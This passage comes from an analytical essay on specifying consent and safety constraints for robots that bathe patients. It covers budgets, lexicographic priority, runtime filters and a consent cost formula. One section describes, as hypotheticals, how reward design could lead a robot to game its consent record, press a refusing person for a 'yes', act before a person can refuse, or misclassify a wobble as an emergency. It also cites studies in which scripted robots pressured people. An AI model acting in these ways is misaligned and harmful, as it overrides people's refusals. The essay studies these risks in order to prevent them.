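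4. Replace λ with λ + η(C − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.
5. Return to step 2.

The designer chooses a budget, and training finds the penalty weight by raising it when the robot exceeds the budget and lowering it when the robot stays under. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) argue for this approach in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* because fixed weights fail to carry over between tasks. The same weight left a simulated humanoid above its motor torque limit but stopped another simulated robot from earning any reward.

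The two bathing trajectories illustrate the update. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the step size is 0.5, and the robot fully relearns the best policy in each round. At λ = 0 it leans in every bath, so C = 1 and λ rises by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Leaning gains 0.51 before the penalty, which is still more than λ, so the robot keeps leaning and λ rises to 0.90. The penalty now exceeds the gain, so the robot stops leaning and λ falls by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.50. The robot then leans in every bath for one round, which raises λ to 0.95, and nine rounds without contact follow before it leans again.

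Over the long run, the robot leans on people in an average of exactly one bath in ten, but no single round has the intended policy. If each round is a day, then on the tenth day the robot leans on everyone it bathes. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets a robot that leans either always or never. Choosing at random among the saved policies of all ten rounds would give the right rate, but storing them all is impractical for large neural networks and long training runs.

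Real algorithms change the policy gradually, and researchers disagree about how fast the multiplier should move. Tessler and colleagues move it more slowly than the policy. They prove that training then settles on a policy within the limit, provided, among other conditions, that any policy exceeding the limit can be improved by a small change. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should move faster than the policy. In his test problem, the best policy picks each of two actions half the time. With a slow multiplier, the policy kept swinging between the two extremes, and with a fast one it settled at one-half, although he had not seen a complete proof that this works in general. The dispute matters most for positive budgets, which may need a randomised policy.

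Castellano and colleagues raise a different concern, that such methods typically guarantee only that the policy will eventually meet the limit and don't bound violations during training. Mestres and colleagues address this by considering only policy updates that keep the estimated cost within its limit, and choosing the one closest to the update that would raise the reward fastest. If the first policy is safe, later ones stay within the limit or close to it with high probability.

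That guarantee requires a lot of data. For a cost between −1 and 1, their formula requires at least 304,000 attempts before each update to keep the sampling error within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence over 1,000 updates. A second requirement grows with the number of parameters in the neural network and is usually much stricter. The team's experiments did not meet these requirements, although the trained robots were safer than the theory alone could guarantee.

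### A task that no fixed weights can express

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-state example in which every choice of fixed weights fails. A robot watches two rooms joined by a corridor. From the corridor it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can either stay or go back to the corridor. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and otherwise as much time as possible in the corridor.

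The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. This puts the robot in each of the three places a third of the time.

Now replace the two requirements with weights. Each step earns 1 in the corridor, λ₁ in room 1 and λ₂ in room 2.

| Weights | What earns the most | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returning to the corridor at every chance | Leaves half the time for two rooms that need two-thirds |
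| One above 1 and larger than the other | Staying in that room | Neglects the other room |
| Both equal and above 1 | Staying in the rooms | Leaves no time for the corridor |
| One equal to 1, the other below | Any mix of the corridor and the first room | Neglects the other room |
| Both equal to 1 | Everything | All policies tie, so the reward gives no guidance |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to update the multipliers while the robot operates and letting the policy see their current values. A neglected room's multiplier grows until the robot goes there, so the multipliers track how far the robot is behind on each requirement. They prove that the long-run shares of time meet the requirements with probability 1. Similarly, a bathing robot with a positive contact budget that had gone long enough without touching anyone's torso would have unused budget, and it would lean on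 the next person.

The failure does not apply to a rule of zero contact, at least in a model with finitely many states and actions. The monitoring task requires a policy that lies between extremes, and a weighted sum can at best make such a policy tie with the extremes. Zero contact is itself an extreme. Deleting the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary decision process, which always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

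A large enough fixed weight would also work in such a model. There are only finitely many non-random policies, so among those that could ever touch the torso there is a smallest risk of doing so, and a finite penalty can be made large enough to outweigh any reward gained by taking that risk.

Multiplier methods can fail when the budget is zero. The guarantee by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, but no policy can have less than zero contact. In the update rule, C − d is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. Suppose even the most careful bath carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of contact. Then λ keeps rising until it passes 10,000, when the expected penalty exceeds the reward of 10 for a finished bath and the robot stays away from the bed.

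### Whether one reward can express every goal

Examples like the monitoring task bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything people mean by goals.

Szepesvári uses CMDPs to challenge it. He warns of a "scalarization fallacy", the idea that you can find the correct multipliers, add the weighted costs to the reward and then solve an ordinary problem. The correct multipliers make the desired policy one of the best, but they may make others equally good. In the bathing example, the correct multiplier is the gain from leaning, about 0.51. At that value, leaning always, never, or in one bath out of ten all earn the same, but only one of these solves the constrained problem.

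Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply by working out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences between gambles over histories, a history being a record of everything observed and done. A single reward with a discount factor can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

- Completeness: the preferences rank any two gambles, or treat them as equally good.
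- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a discount factor.

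Budgets can break the independence axiom. Suppose contact may average at most 0.1 steps per bath. A careful bath cleans two patches with no contact. A fast bath cleans three but touches the torso for one step in every five baths, an average of 0.2, so it exceeds the limit and the careful bath ranks higher. If a coin toss decides whether the bath takes place, the careful plan averages one patch and no contact, while the fast plan averages 1.5 patches and 0.1 contact steps. The fast plan is now within the limit and ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and show that budgets can also break the continuity axiom.

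The two sides agree about the mathematics. Szepesvári concludes that a single reward is too limited for such problems. Bowling and colleagues argue that the goal itself can be at fault, because a CMDP may express preferences that fail standard conditions of rationality. Their objection is strong in the bathing case. The coin toss changed nothing about either bath, yet cancelling some baths allowed unconsented contact in the ones that went ahead. Probably no resident would want her permission to work that way.

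Consent poses a particular problem for the fifth condition, which requires that past events leave the ranking of future ones unchanged. Once a person withdraws permission to touch her shoulder, a touch there goes from acceptable to unacceptable. The designer can fix this by recording "touched with permission" and "touched without permission" as different events, which is another reason to include the permission state in the reward function's inputs.

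In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right policy the best one, arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. By this test, a single reward can express a combination of several objectives only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. It therefore cannot express constraints or strict priorities, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree.

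They also note that for any single non-random policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it optimal. So a single reward might well make the best contact-free bath optimal, as the large fixed weight did above. But training produces imperfect policies, and the same reward would still rank some of these above others with less contact because they clean more.

Skalse and Abate also study *modal* tasks, which concern what the robot could do as well as what it does. Their example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A bathing robot might always need to be able to put the person's arm down within two seconds of being told to stop. Whether it can do so depends on its motors, the bed and how the person is lying. In any one setting, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal task, but no single reward does so in every setting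 unless the modal part makes no real difference. The designer would therefore have to work out which positions allow a quick release for each new bed and patient.

### Why "never, whatever the gain" breaks continuity

A robot giving a bath could produce three outcomes: an excellent bath without torso contact, an adequate bath without torso contact, or a bath with torso contact that the person has refused. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and third outcomes to be exactly as good as the second.

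Assigning a single number to each outcome always produces such a gamble. If the excellent bath is worth 10, the adequate one 9 and the one with contact −1,000, the break-even chance of contact is 1 in 1,010. With −1,000,000 it is about one in a million. If the rule is "never, whatever the gain", there is no break-even point, because the adequate bath is better at any chance of contact above zero and the excellent bath is better only when the chance is exactly zero.

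Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this condition *Safety First*. They build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who dropped continuity and kept completeness, transitivity and independence. Each outcome then has a list of numbers instead of one, and in comparisons each number matters only when all earlier ones are equal. With a single kind of unacceptable outcome, two numbers are enough. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary value, and the unacceptable one gets (−1, 0). The average of the first number is then minus the probability of the unacceptable outcome.

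This *lexicographic* ordering violates only continuity, so a coin toss can't reverse the ranking as it did under a budget. But the ordering may be stricter than what people mean. A woman who asks for a bath and refuses torso contact presumably knows that machines slip. She may mean that the robot must never touch her torso to save time, and still accept a one-in-a-million risk of accidental contact. Under Safety First, going without a bath ranks above a bath with that risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be less common in practice.

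### Strict priority

To follow a strict priority, the robot finds the actions that are best for the top objective and uses the next objective only to choose among them. For example, if two routes to the arm have the same risk of torso contact, the robot takes the faster one, but if one route has even a slightly lower risk, it takes that one, however slow.

When a contact-free policy exists, strict priority and a zero budget lead to the same choice. They differ when none exists. The zero budget then has no solution, whereas strict priority selects the policy with the least contact. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, if every component of the reward is discounted, some non-random policy is best from every starting state. The robot therefore needs no dice, and how it treats one resident doesn't depend on how the others lie. (The proof doesn't directly cover the two-number version above,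 because its safety component is undiscounted.)

Relying on exact ties is a weakness in practice. A robot that estimates risk from data will almost never find two actions with identical estimates, so it will choose nearly every action by the top objective alone and may ignore cleaning altogether. Designers can treat risks within some tolerance as equal, and some lexicographic algorithms allow this. But the tolerance is again an amount of contact risk that the robot may accept to do its task.

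In the two-number version, an unacceptable event ends the comparison, so once the robot has touched the torso, nothing it does afterwards changes the score. It then has no reason to lift its forearm or avoid a second touch. The designer can fix this by making the first number a running count of contact steps, which the general theory allows.

Deciding which objective comes first is also hard. If ending unconsented contact ranks above preventing injury, the robot holding up the person's forearm should drop her arm when she tells it to stop. If preventing injury always ranks first, the robot may hold her torso against her will to reduce her risk of a fall by one in a billion. Neither order is acceptable without exceptions, such as advance permission for the seconds it takes to lower the arm.

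### Runtime filters

The methods described so far shape the policy during training. A runtime filter checks each command as the robot operates, so it enforces a limit at every step. Wachi and colleagues relate such limits to *control barrier functions*, which engineers use to keep a machine inside a safe region.

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. To keep the robot's forearm at least 0.1 m from the person's torso, the designer can set

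h = distance − 0.1 m

The filter allows the margin h to shrink only in proportion to its size. With a rate of 2 per second, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −2h

If the person lies still, h shrinks at the forearm's approach speed, so the permitted approach speed is 2 × (distance − 0.1). The limit is 1.0 m/s at 0.6 m from the torso, 0.2 m/s at 0.2 m, and zero at 0.1 m. If the robot always moves at the limit, its margin after t seconds is h₀e^(−2t), where h₀ is the starting margin, so the margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

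The filter usually outputs the allowed command closest to the policy's command. Suppose that at 0.2 m the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the torso and 0.3 m/s along the arm. The filter cuts the first to 0.2 m/s and leaves the second unchanged, so the robot can continue wiping.

The permission state determines which barriers apply. While the person allows the forearm to rest on her shoulder, the filter has no barrier there. If she withdraws permission, the barrier takes effect while the forearm is still touching her, so the distance is 0 and h is −0.1 m. The rule then requires the forearm to retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster. This minimum speed falls as the forearm moves away, and a forearm retreating at the minimum would be almost 9 cm from the shoulder after one second.

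For a model with a finite number of states and actions, the equivalent is a *shield*, which blocks every action that could lead to a violation. Designers can identify these actions from the k values above. They can also write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at no time does the robot touch the torso while permission is absent", and derive the shield from that.

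Mestres and colleagues point out that a filter can guarantee safety without producing a good policy under the constraint. A policy trained to reach across the torso will keep commanding that motion, and the filter will hold the robot at the edge of the margin, where it may stall with the person's arm half washed. If the filter is on during training, the policy can learn to go around the torso.

### When no action satisfies every constraint

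Sometimes no command satisfies the filter's rule. Suppose the forearm is 0.2 m from the person's torso and she rolls towards it at 0.5 m/s. The margin may shrink at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the robot must retreat at 0.3 m/s or faster, which is impossible if its top speed is 0.25 m/s. Two barriers can also conflict. If the forearm is between the torso and the other arm, 7 cm from both, the torso barrier requires it to move towards the arm and the arm barrier requires it to move towards the torso.

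The designer has to decide in advance what the filter does when no command satisfies every rule. Freezing is the simplest response, but a frozen robot may be holding someone's arm in the air or blocking her way out of bed. The filter could instead choose the command that breaks the rules by the smallest amount, but this treats a centimetre of margin around the elbow like a centimetre around the torso unless the designer adds weights or an order of priority. Adding them means making the same trade-offs in the filter that the constraint had removed from the reward.

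Mestres and colleagues face a similar situation during training when no policy update satisfies their condition. Their algorithm then ignores the task reward and updates the policy only to reduce the cost. A bathing robot could likewise stop washing and use all of its movement to end the unconsented contact, subject to a limit on force.

It would be better to find out beforehand whether a set of constraints can be met. For a zero budget in a finite model, the designer can keep deleting actions that might lead to contact or to a state with no actions left. The budget can be met if the starting state still has an action when there is nothing more to delete. Positive budgets are harder to check. Szepesvári shows that deciding whether any non-random policy satisfies a set of budgets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. His proof turns the search for a route that visits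 every point on a map exactly once into this problem. If the policy may randomise and all costs share one discount factor, the check reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can usually solve quickly.

### Dependence on sensors and models

The barrier calculation assumes that the robot knows the distance to the torso. If a blanket makes the torso look 5 cm farther away, the robot will approach at 0.2 m/s when the true distance is 0.15 m and the correct limit is 0.1 m/s. With an error of 10 cm, the robot may be touching her when the filter calculates that it has just reached the edge of the margin. Delay has a similar effect. If a person rolls toward the robot at 0.5 m/s, a camera delay of 0.2 seconds can use up the whole 10 cm margin.

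A wider margin would allow for larger errors, but bathing leaves little space for one. The inner side of the upper arm lies within a few centimetres of the torso, so a filter that keeps the whole robot 10 cm from the torso would prevent it from washing there. The designer can exempt the washcloth and the hand that holds it, but these are the parts most likely to brush against the torso.

The calculation also assumes that the arm follows speed commands exactly. A robot approaching at the permitted 1.0 m/s from 0.6 m away must brake at 2 m/s². If the designer raises the rate from 2 to 5 per second to make the robot quicker, the permitted speed at that distance becomes 2.5 m/s and the required braking 12.5 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity. An arm that can't brake that hard will overshoot, even though every command passed the filter.

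The training methods depend on models in other ways. An expected-cost budget holds for the movements and probabilities in the simulator, so if the simulated patient never coughs, the budget looks easier to meet than it is. Deleting unsafe actions requires a complete list of what can happen next, though not exact probabilities, and a single missing possibility can make a forbidden action look safe. Testing can't fully make up for these model errors. If a robot gives 3,000 baths without touching a torso, this shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate of torso contact is below about one in a thousand baths, assuming the baths are independent and typical of later ones.

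All of these methods also take the permission state as given. If the record still lists a person's shoulder as permitted after she has changed her mind, even a perfect filter with perfect sensors will let the robot's forearm stay there.

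## What consent requires of a specification: legal, ethical and design analysis

A permission state can record exactly what a person said even when their consent isn't valid. Suppose the robot undressed the woman in the bed, ran the water and only then asked whether it could wash her. She agreed because she was cold. The record reads "yes" for both arms, and every penalty, constraint and filter described so far would let the robot go ahead.

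### What makes a "yes" valid

*When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) takes its conditions for consent from tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as battery. The person must have the capacity to consent, agree voluntarily and have the information she needs to decide. She can attach conditions and can revoke her consent at any time. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and open to withdrawal. But as *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* points out, legislators designed those rules for data processing, not physical contact. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers physical robots and requires manufacturers to assess hazards, but it doesn't require a robot to check that people have agreed to what it is about to do.

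Giving someone information does not always mean that she understands it. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, mention a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without understanding that she will lose a whole organ. A robot's appearance can also mislead people about what it does. A robot can close its eyes and keep watching through a camera elsewhere on its body, so a woman who lets it undress her may wrongly believe that it isn't looking. Berzuk and colleagues call the match between a person's understanding and the technical reality *perceptual congruence*. They doubt that explaining the robot beforehand can ensure it, because people respond to lifelike machines partly by instinct.

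Their other test is autonomy, meaning whether the robot's design leaves the person a real choice. They describe a robot that can hand someone an object but can't take it back. A bathing robot that can't pause halfway has a similar flaw, since anyone who withdraws permission ends up wet and undressed.

A patient's capacity to consent is hard to record because it can change. A patient who can decide about her bath in the morning may be too sedated to do so in the evening, so a single assessment on admission isn't enough. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers worried particularly about obtaining informed consent from psychiatric patients. Berzuk and colleagues note that the law typically treats vulnerability as a fixed status. They favour the view that it depends on the situation and that a robot's design can increase it.

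### Explicit, implicit and presumed consent

Sarathy and colleagues, who are robotics researchers, also sort consent by what the person wants and what the other party has reason to believe.

| Kind | Meaning in tort law | Example during a bath |
|---|---|---|
| Express (explicit) | She states that she is willing | "You can wash my arm" |
| Inferred (implicit) | Her conduct shows that she is willing | She holds out her arm to the washcloth |
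| Apparent | She isn't willing, but the other party reasonably believes that she is | She hates touch but lies still, as willing patients do |
| Presumed | She hasn't agreed, but the other party reasonably believes that she would if asked | The robot catches her as she slides off the bed |
| Constructive | The law allows a minor act despite her objection | The robot blocks her way while staff clear up broken glass |

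Express and inferred consent are both *actual* consent, which Sarathy and colleagues define as a state of mind. A person's words or gestures are only evidence of it. Apparent consent alone can protect the other party from liability, but in their account the act is still morally wrong. In one of their examples, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who has never seen a doctor and, unknown to the nurse, is averse to touch. If the nurse had known this, custom would not have been a defence.

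A designer who only wants to avoid lawsuits could therefore aim for apparent consent, but preventing unconsented contact requires aiming for actual consent. A simulation can base the penalty directly on the patient's programmed wishes, while a real robot can base it only on its record of what she said and did.

Presumed consent requires strong justification. Sarathy and colleagues describe an emergency in which a bystander pushes a child out of traffic and the child's arm breaks. They also describe tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions, which is minor and customary. The woman in the bed has already refused a brush against her torso, so the robot has no reason to believe that she would agree if asked. This is true even though a designer might want to treat the brush like the shoulder tap because many patients wouldn't mind it.

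Reluctant consent may also be legally valid. Suppose a taxi passenger sits silently while the driver takes her through an area she associates with past trauma. The driver may have a legal defence, but Sarathy and colleagues think he should notice her discomfort and look for another route. A record with only "yes" and "no" omits that discomfort. If the woman in the bed says "fine" while turning her face away, the robot could at least offer to stop.

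### A cost for each refused contact

For each body part i and time step t, let xᵢ(t) be 1 if the robot is touching that part and 0 otherwise. Let nᵢ(t) be 1 if the permission state is "no" for that part, purpose and time, and 0 if it is "yes". The cost of unconsented contact is then

c(t) = Σᵢ xᵢ(t) · nᵢ(t)

which is the number of refused body parts that the robot is touching at that moment. If its forearm rests on the permitted shoulder and also brushes the torso for three steps, the total cost is 3. The designer can subtract this cost from the reward with a weight, put a budget on it, or use a filter to hold it at zero.

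The formula doesn't include force, so it penalises a light brush as much as a shove. Force needs a separate limit, which consent shouldn't lift. Criminal law has a similar rule. Sarathy and colleagues note that consent is sometimes no defence to a charge of assault with a dangerous weapon.

The designer also has to decide what a blank entry means. *Consent Chain Degradation* proposes a record that lists the person, the permitted actions, the places or body regions, a time window, any exclusions, and whether one robot may pass the permission to another. That last entry is "no" unless the person says otherwise. The same default makes sense for every body part, because contact is unconsented whenever the person hasn't permitted it, even if they never refused it.

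A contact sensor can't supply most of the formula's inputs, such as the purpose of a touch. Sarathy and colleagues describe a restaurant host who steps close to a guest and says "May I?" The guest extends his arms, and the host takes his coat. The same gesture would not have given the host permission to search him. A hand on the woman's upper arm may be washing it or moving her out of the way, and the pressure can be the same in both cases. The robot's plan would distinguish the two, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements may have no explicit plan. The designer can work around this by tying each permission to a stage of the task, such as washing the left arm.

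Permission can also expire without anyone speaking. The woman allowed the forearm to rest on her shoulder during the wiping, so n for the shoulder changes from 0 to 1 when the wiping ends. If each new touch feels like a separate intrusion, the designer can also add a penalty each time contact begins.

Sarathy and colleagues distinguish cues that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now, revoke it, or set a condition on it. A diner who covers his glass and says "not yet" expects the waiter to come back. A robot that recorded this as "no" might never offer again, and one that recorded it as "yes" would pour. A robot should also need less evidence to stop than to start, because wrongly detecting a "stop" leads to an extra question, while missing one leads to unconsented contact.

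The robot must also work out who initiated the contact. *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) studied how people touch a humanoid robot in virtual reality. One scenario encouraged them to correct the robot by touching its arm or hand, and the arm stopped when they did. Suppose the woman in the bed pushes the robot's arm away with a hand it has no permission to touch. The formula as written penalizes the robot for contact she made. A robot trained on it could learn to keep its arm out of her reach, which would take away one of her ways to refuse.

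So x should be 1 only when the robot makes the contact, or prolongs it after she has refused. Comparing how fast the two bodies were moving just before they met roughly shows which one made the contact, but the robot could get around this test by holding its forearm a centimetre above her torso and letting her next breath close the gap. To prevent this, the designer can also attribute to the robot any contact that follows its own move into a safety margin.

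### Consent passed from robot to robot

*Consent Chain Degradation* considers a patient who has agreed to let a nurse robot help with daily care. The nurse robot delegates a medicine delivery to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot administer the dose. The bedside robot has no information about the original conversation.

The paper proposes a score for deciding when to ask the patient again. It is a weighted sum of four numbers between 0 and 1, for how irreversible the action is, how old the consent is, how many robots the permission has passed through, and how ambiguous the patient's words were. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4, and the other three have 0.2 each. In this example, giving the medicine rates 0.6 for irreversibility. The consent is three hours old out of a maximum of eight (0.375), the permission has reached the third robot out of a maximum of five (0.6), and "daily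 care" rates 0.3 for ambiguity. After weighting, the score is

0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

This is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead without asking. The weights are illustrative, and the framework has yet to be built and tested.

Because the score is a weighted sum, low values can offset a high one. For example, a single robot relying on an hour-old permission to wash a frail patient, with an irreversibility of 0.7 and the same ambiguity as before, scores about 0.41 and would not ask. The framework prevents this with a hard rule that requires fresh consent for any irreversible action, whatever the score, and it classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible. Taken literally, this rule could require the robot to ask before every stroke of the washcloth, and the paper warns that people who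 get too many requests start approving them without thought. A workable compromise might be to ask for fresh consent once per bath, naming the body parts to be washed, and to ask again whenever the robot needs to go beyond them.

Instructions can also become broader as robots pass them on. The paper measures this as the share of the actions permitted under the last robot's interpretation that the person never allowed. Suppose a patient agreed to have both arms washed, but the last robot received "wash her upper body" and interpreted this as both arms, the chest and the back. She agreed to two of those four areas, so the measure is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A filter that uses the last robot's version would let it touch her chest, so every robot should check the patient's original permission.

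The framework does not yet handle withdrawal of consent. If a "stop" command takes half a second to reach a robot hand moving at 0.2 m/s, the hand travels another 10 cm across the person's skin. The framework also provides no way to check whether the original consent was freely given. The paper uses the term *fabrication* for cases where the first robot only inferred consent and later robots treat the inference as permission. Recording how the robot obtained each "yes" would at least make such cases visible.

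### Why a confident robot doesn't ask

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for a task that requires touching a person's shoulder. The record has no entry for the shoulder, but the robot estimates from her posture that there is a 95% chance she consents. The penalty is 20 for unconsented contact and 1 for asking. If the robot asks, it touches her only if she agrees. If it touches her without asking, it earns the 10 for the task whether or not she consents.

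Touch without asking: 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9

Ask first: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

The robot doesn't ask. In one such case out of 20, it touches someone who would have refused.

With a task reward R, a penalty w, a cost of asking k and a probability of consent p, asking is better only if

w > R + k/(1 − p)

At 95% confidence that a touch is welcome, the penalty for unwelcome contact must exceed 10 + 1/0.05 = 30 for the robot to ask first. The 10 cancels the task reward that the robot earns from an unwelcome touch. The 1/0.05 offsets the reward it loses by asking every time, when only one answer in 20 changes what it does. At 99% confidence the penalty must exceed 110, and at 99.9% it must exceed 1,010. With a fixed penalty, a robot that gets better at reading people will therefore ask them less.

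Giving the task reward only for permitted contact removes the first term and lowers the threshold from 30 to 20, but the robot still has no reason to ask once it is confident enough.

People may want a robot to ask before acting even when it could guess their answer, so asking may serve a purpose beyond getting information. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four older adults about robotic furniture. The participants often wanted it to get explicit confirmation before it closed a drawer or moved, though they were happy for it to approach unprompted when their hands were full. Four people's views on furniture are weak evidence about touch, but touching someone's body seems to call for at least as much care as closing a drawer.

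Philosophical work on sexual consent offers a reason to ask first, however likely the person is to consent. *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* argues that people have a duty to take adequate measures to find out whether a partner is willing. The argument is meant to hold whether consent is a state of mind or requires outward behaviour. By analogy, a robot that touches someone on a guess has done something wrong even if the guess was right, but the reward above gives it the full 10 for a correct guess.

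A runtime filter can enforce such a duty by blocking contact with any body part for which the robot has no answer. The 95% estimate could help the robot choose when and how to ask, but it couldn't replace the person's answer. Sarathy and colleagues leave open whether a robot should ask or settle for apparent consent, and note that asking about every small movement would be a burden. Better displays may make it easier to inform people. *Mirror Skin* (2025) uses the robot's skin as a display that shows where the robot plans to touch. But a robot that treats silence after the display as a "yes" is still guessing whether the person consents.

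### How the reward can work against refusal

The way rewards are calculated in these examples also creates incentives to get around a refusal, though in none of the cases below did a robot learn to do so from its reward.

A robot can learn to read ambiguity as assent if its penalty for touching depends on its own record of consent. Suppose a person mumbles something that means "yes" 60% of the time, and the robot's own network sets the permission state. If the cost depends on that state, recording "yes" earns 10 with no penalty and recording "no" earns nothing, so training would push the network towards "yes". If the cost instead depends on what the person wanted, touching her yields 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2 on average, while asking again yields 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 if she then answers clearly, so the robot does better by asking. This is a reason to train the part that interprets consent separately,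 on whether its readings match what people later say they meant.

*Pressing for a "yes".* After a refusal, another request subtracts 1 from the robot's reward and a "yes" adds 10, so the robot gains on average by asking again whenever the chance of a "yes" is above 10%. In experiments, people have given in to robots that researchers scripted to apply pressure. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants did menial tasks and knew that they could quit at any time. When participants tried to quit, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Another robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background. A bathing robot might also gain influence through touch, because studies cited in *Mirror Skin* found that touch can increase trust.

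A robot's job can also call for persuasion. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines plans for a robot that would remind nursing home residents of therapy sessions and guide them there, so that they arrive on time and staff have less work. Rewarding punctual arrivals would give that robot an incentive to keep asking a resident who had refused. Encouraging someone to attend therapy is ordinary care, but repeatedly asking to touch her is harder to defend. The designer could have the robot treat a refusal as final until the resident raises the subject herself, unless she said "not yet".

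Discounting can give a robot an incentive to act before a person refuses, because waiting for an answer delays the reward. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a two-second wait reduces a reward of 10 to about 8.2, and a five-second wait reduces it to about 6.1. If a blank entry counts as "yes", the robot earns the most by starting at once, and people who speak slowly lose their chance to refuse. Treating blank entries as "no" removes most of this incentive. The designer can also pause the discounting while the person is deciding.

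### Limits on each act, or a total to minimise

The cost c(t) can limit each act or form part of a total that the robot tries to keep small. Robert Nozick defended the first approach for human rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called rights *side constraints*, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good it would achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a case in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. Nozick held that A must not kill B, even though doing so would mean fewer killings.

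Critics find this paradoxical. If killing is wrong because of its bad results, they argue, fewer killings should be better. Nozick replied that people live separate lives. No larger being suffers B's death and enjoys the rescue of the others, so killing B simply uses him for their benefit.

Suppose a nurse leans over the bed, and the robot can avoid brushing the patient's torso twice only by pushing the nurse aside with its elbow. A robot that minimises total unconsented contact pushes the nurse, because this makes one contact instead of two, whereas a side constraint forbids the push. If the total also includes contact made by other people, the robot might grab a confused resident to stop him from grabbing three others.

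However, a strict constraint could leave a robot unable to move in a crowded corridor, where every stranger's entry in the permission state is blank. Sarathy and colleagues explain that in a busy restaurant, custom can excuse one customer for bumping into another, unless he knew that the other person objected to touch. A designer could similarly allow light, accidental contact with a bystander's arm. But bystanders should have some say in this, and a care home's agreement to use the robot doesn't give them one. The design resource *Privacy*, from the HRI Value Compass, describes consent as often distributed among users, bystanders and the institutions that deploy a robot.

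In a rescue, both approaches can fail. Suppose the woman is sliding head first off the bed, and the robot can catch her only by the torso. A side constraint against refused contact forbids the catch. Minimising unconsented contact also rules it out, because that objective counts the catch but not the fall. Presumed consent gives a better answer, because someone who refuses torso contact during a wash would probably still want the robot to catch her if the danger is real, there is no time to ask, and the robot lets go as soon as she is safe.

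If she has said "not even if I fall", presumed consent no longer applies. Only constructive consent would permit the catch, and Sarathy and colleagues call such consent controversial because it disregards what the person says. Nozick strongly opposed paternalism, but the encyclopedia notes that his argument about separate lives doesn't rule paternalism out. His argument is against sacrificing one person for another, whereas the robot would be overriding the woman's choice for her own benefit. To forbid the catch, Nozick must also claim that rights protect people's choices even when those choices harm them. The designer can avoid most of this dispute by having the robot ask her before the bath whether it may catch her.

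If an emergency exception removes the penalty for unconsented contact, a robot that classifies emergencies itself could avoid the penalty by treating a wobble as a fall. This is again an argument rather than an observed case, but it is a good reason to use a separate fall detector and have staff review each use of the exception.

Both approaches also fail when a patient lacks the capacity to consent. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to give valid consent to any contact, so every entry in her permission state is "no". The robot then satisfies the side constraint and reaches the minimum of zero by never washing her, because neither approach accounts for neglect. Many legal systems let someone else decide for such a patient, so the permission state should record who gave permission and with what authority. Her nod isn't enough to authorise a bath, but the robot should stop if she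 pulls away, even if her guardian has agreed.

### An absolute rule when the facts are uncertain

In Nozick's example, A knows that he would be killing B, but a robot is rarely certain whether a touch is permitted. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to apply an absolute prohibition to an act that only might violate it, and finds a problem with each.

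If the prohibition on unconsented contact applied whenever there was any chance of a violation, the robot could never touch anyone, because it might have misheard even a clear "yes". The prohibition would almost never apply if it required certainty of a violation, so a robot that was 95% sure of a refusal could go ahead if the task was valuable enough.

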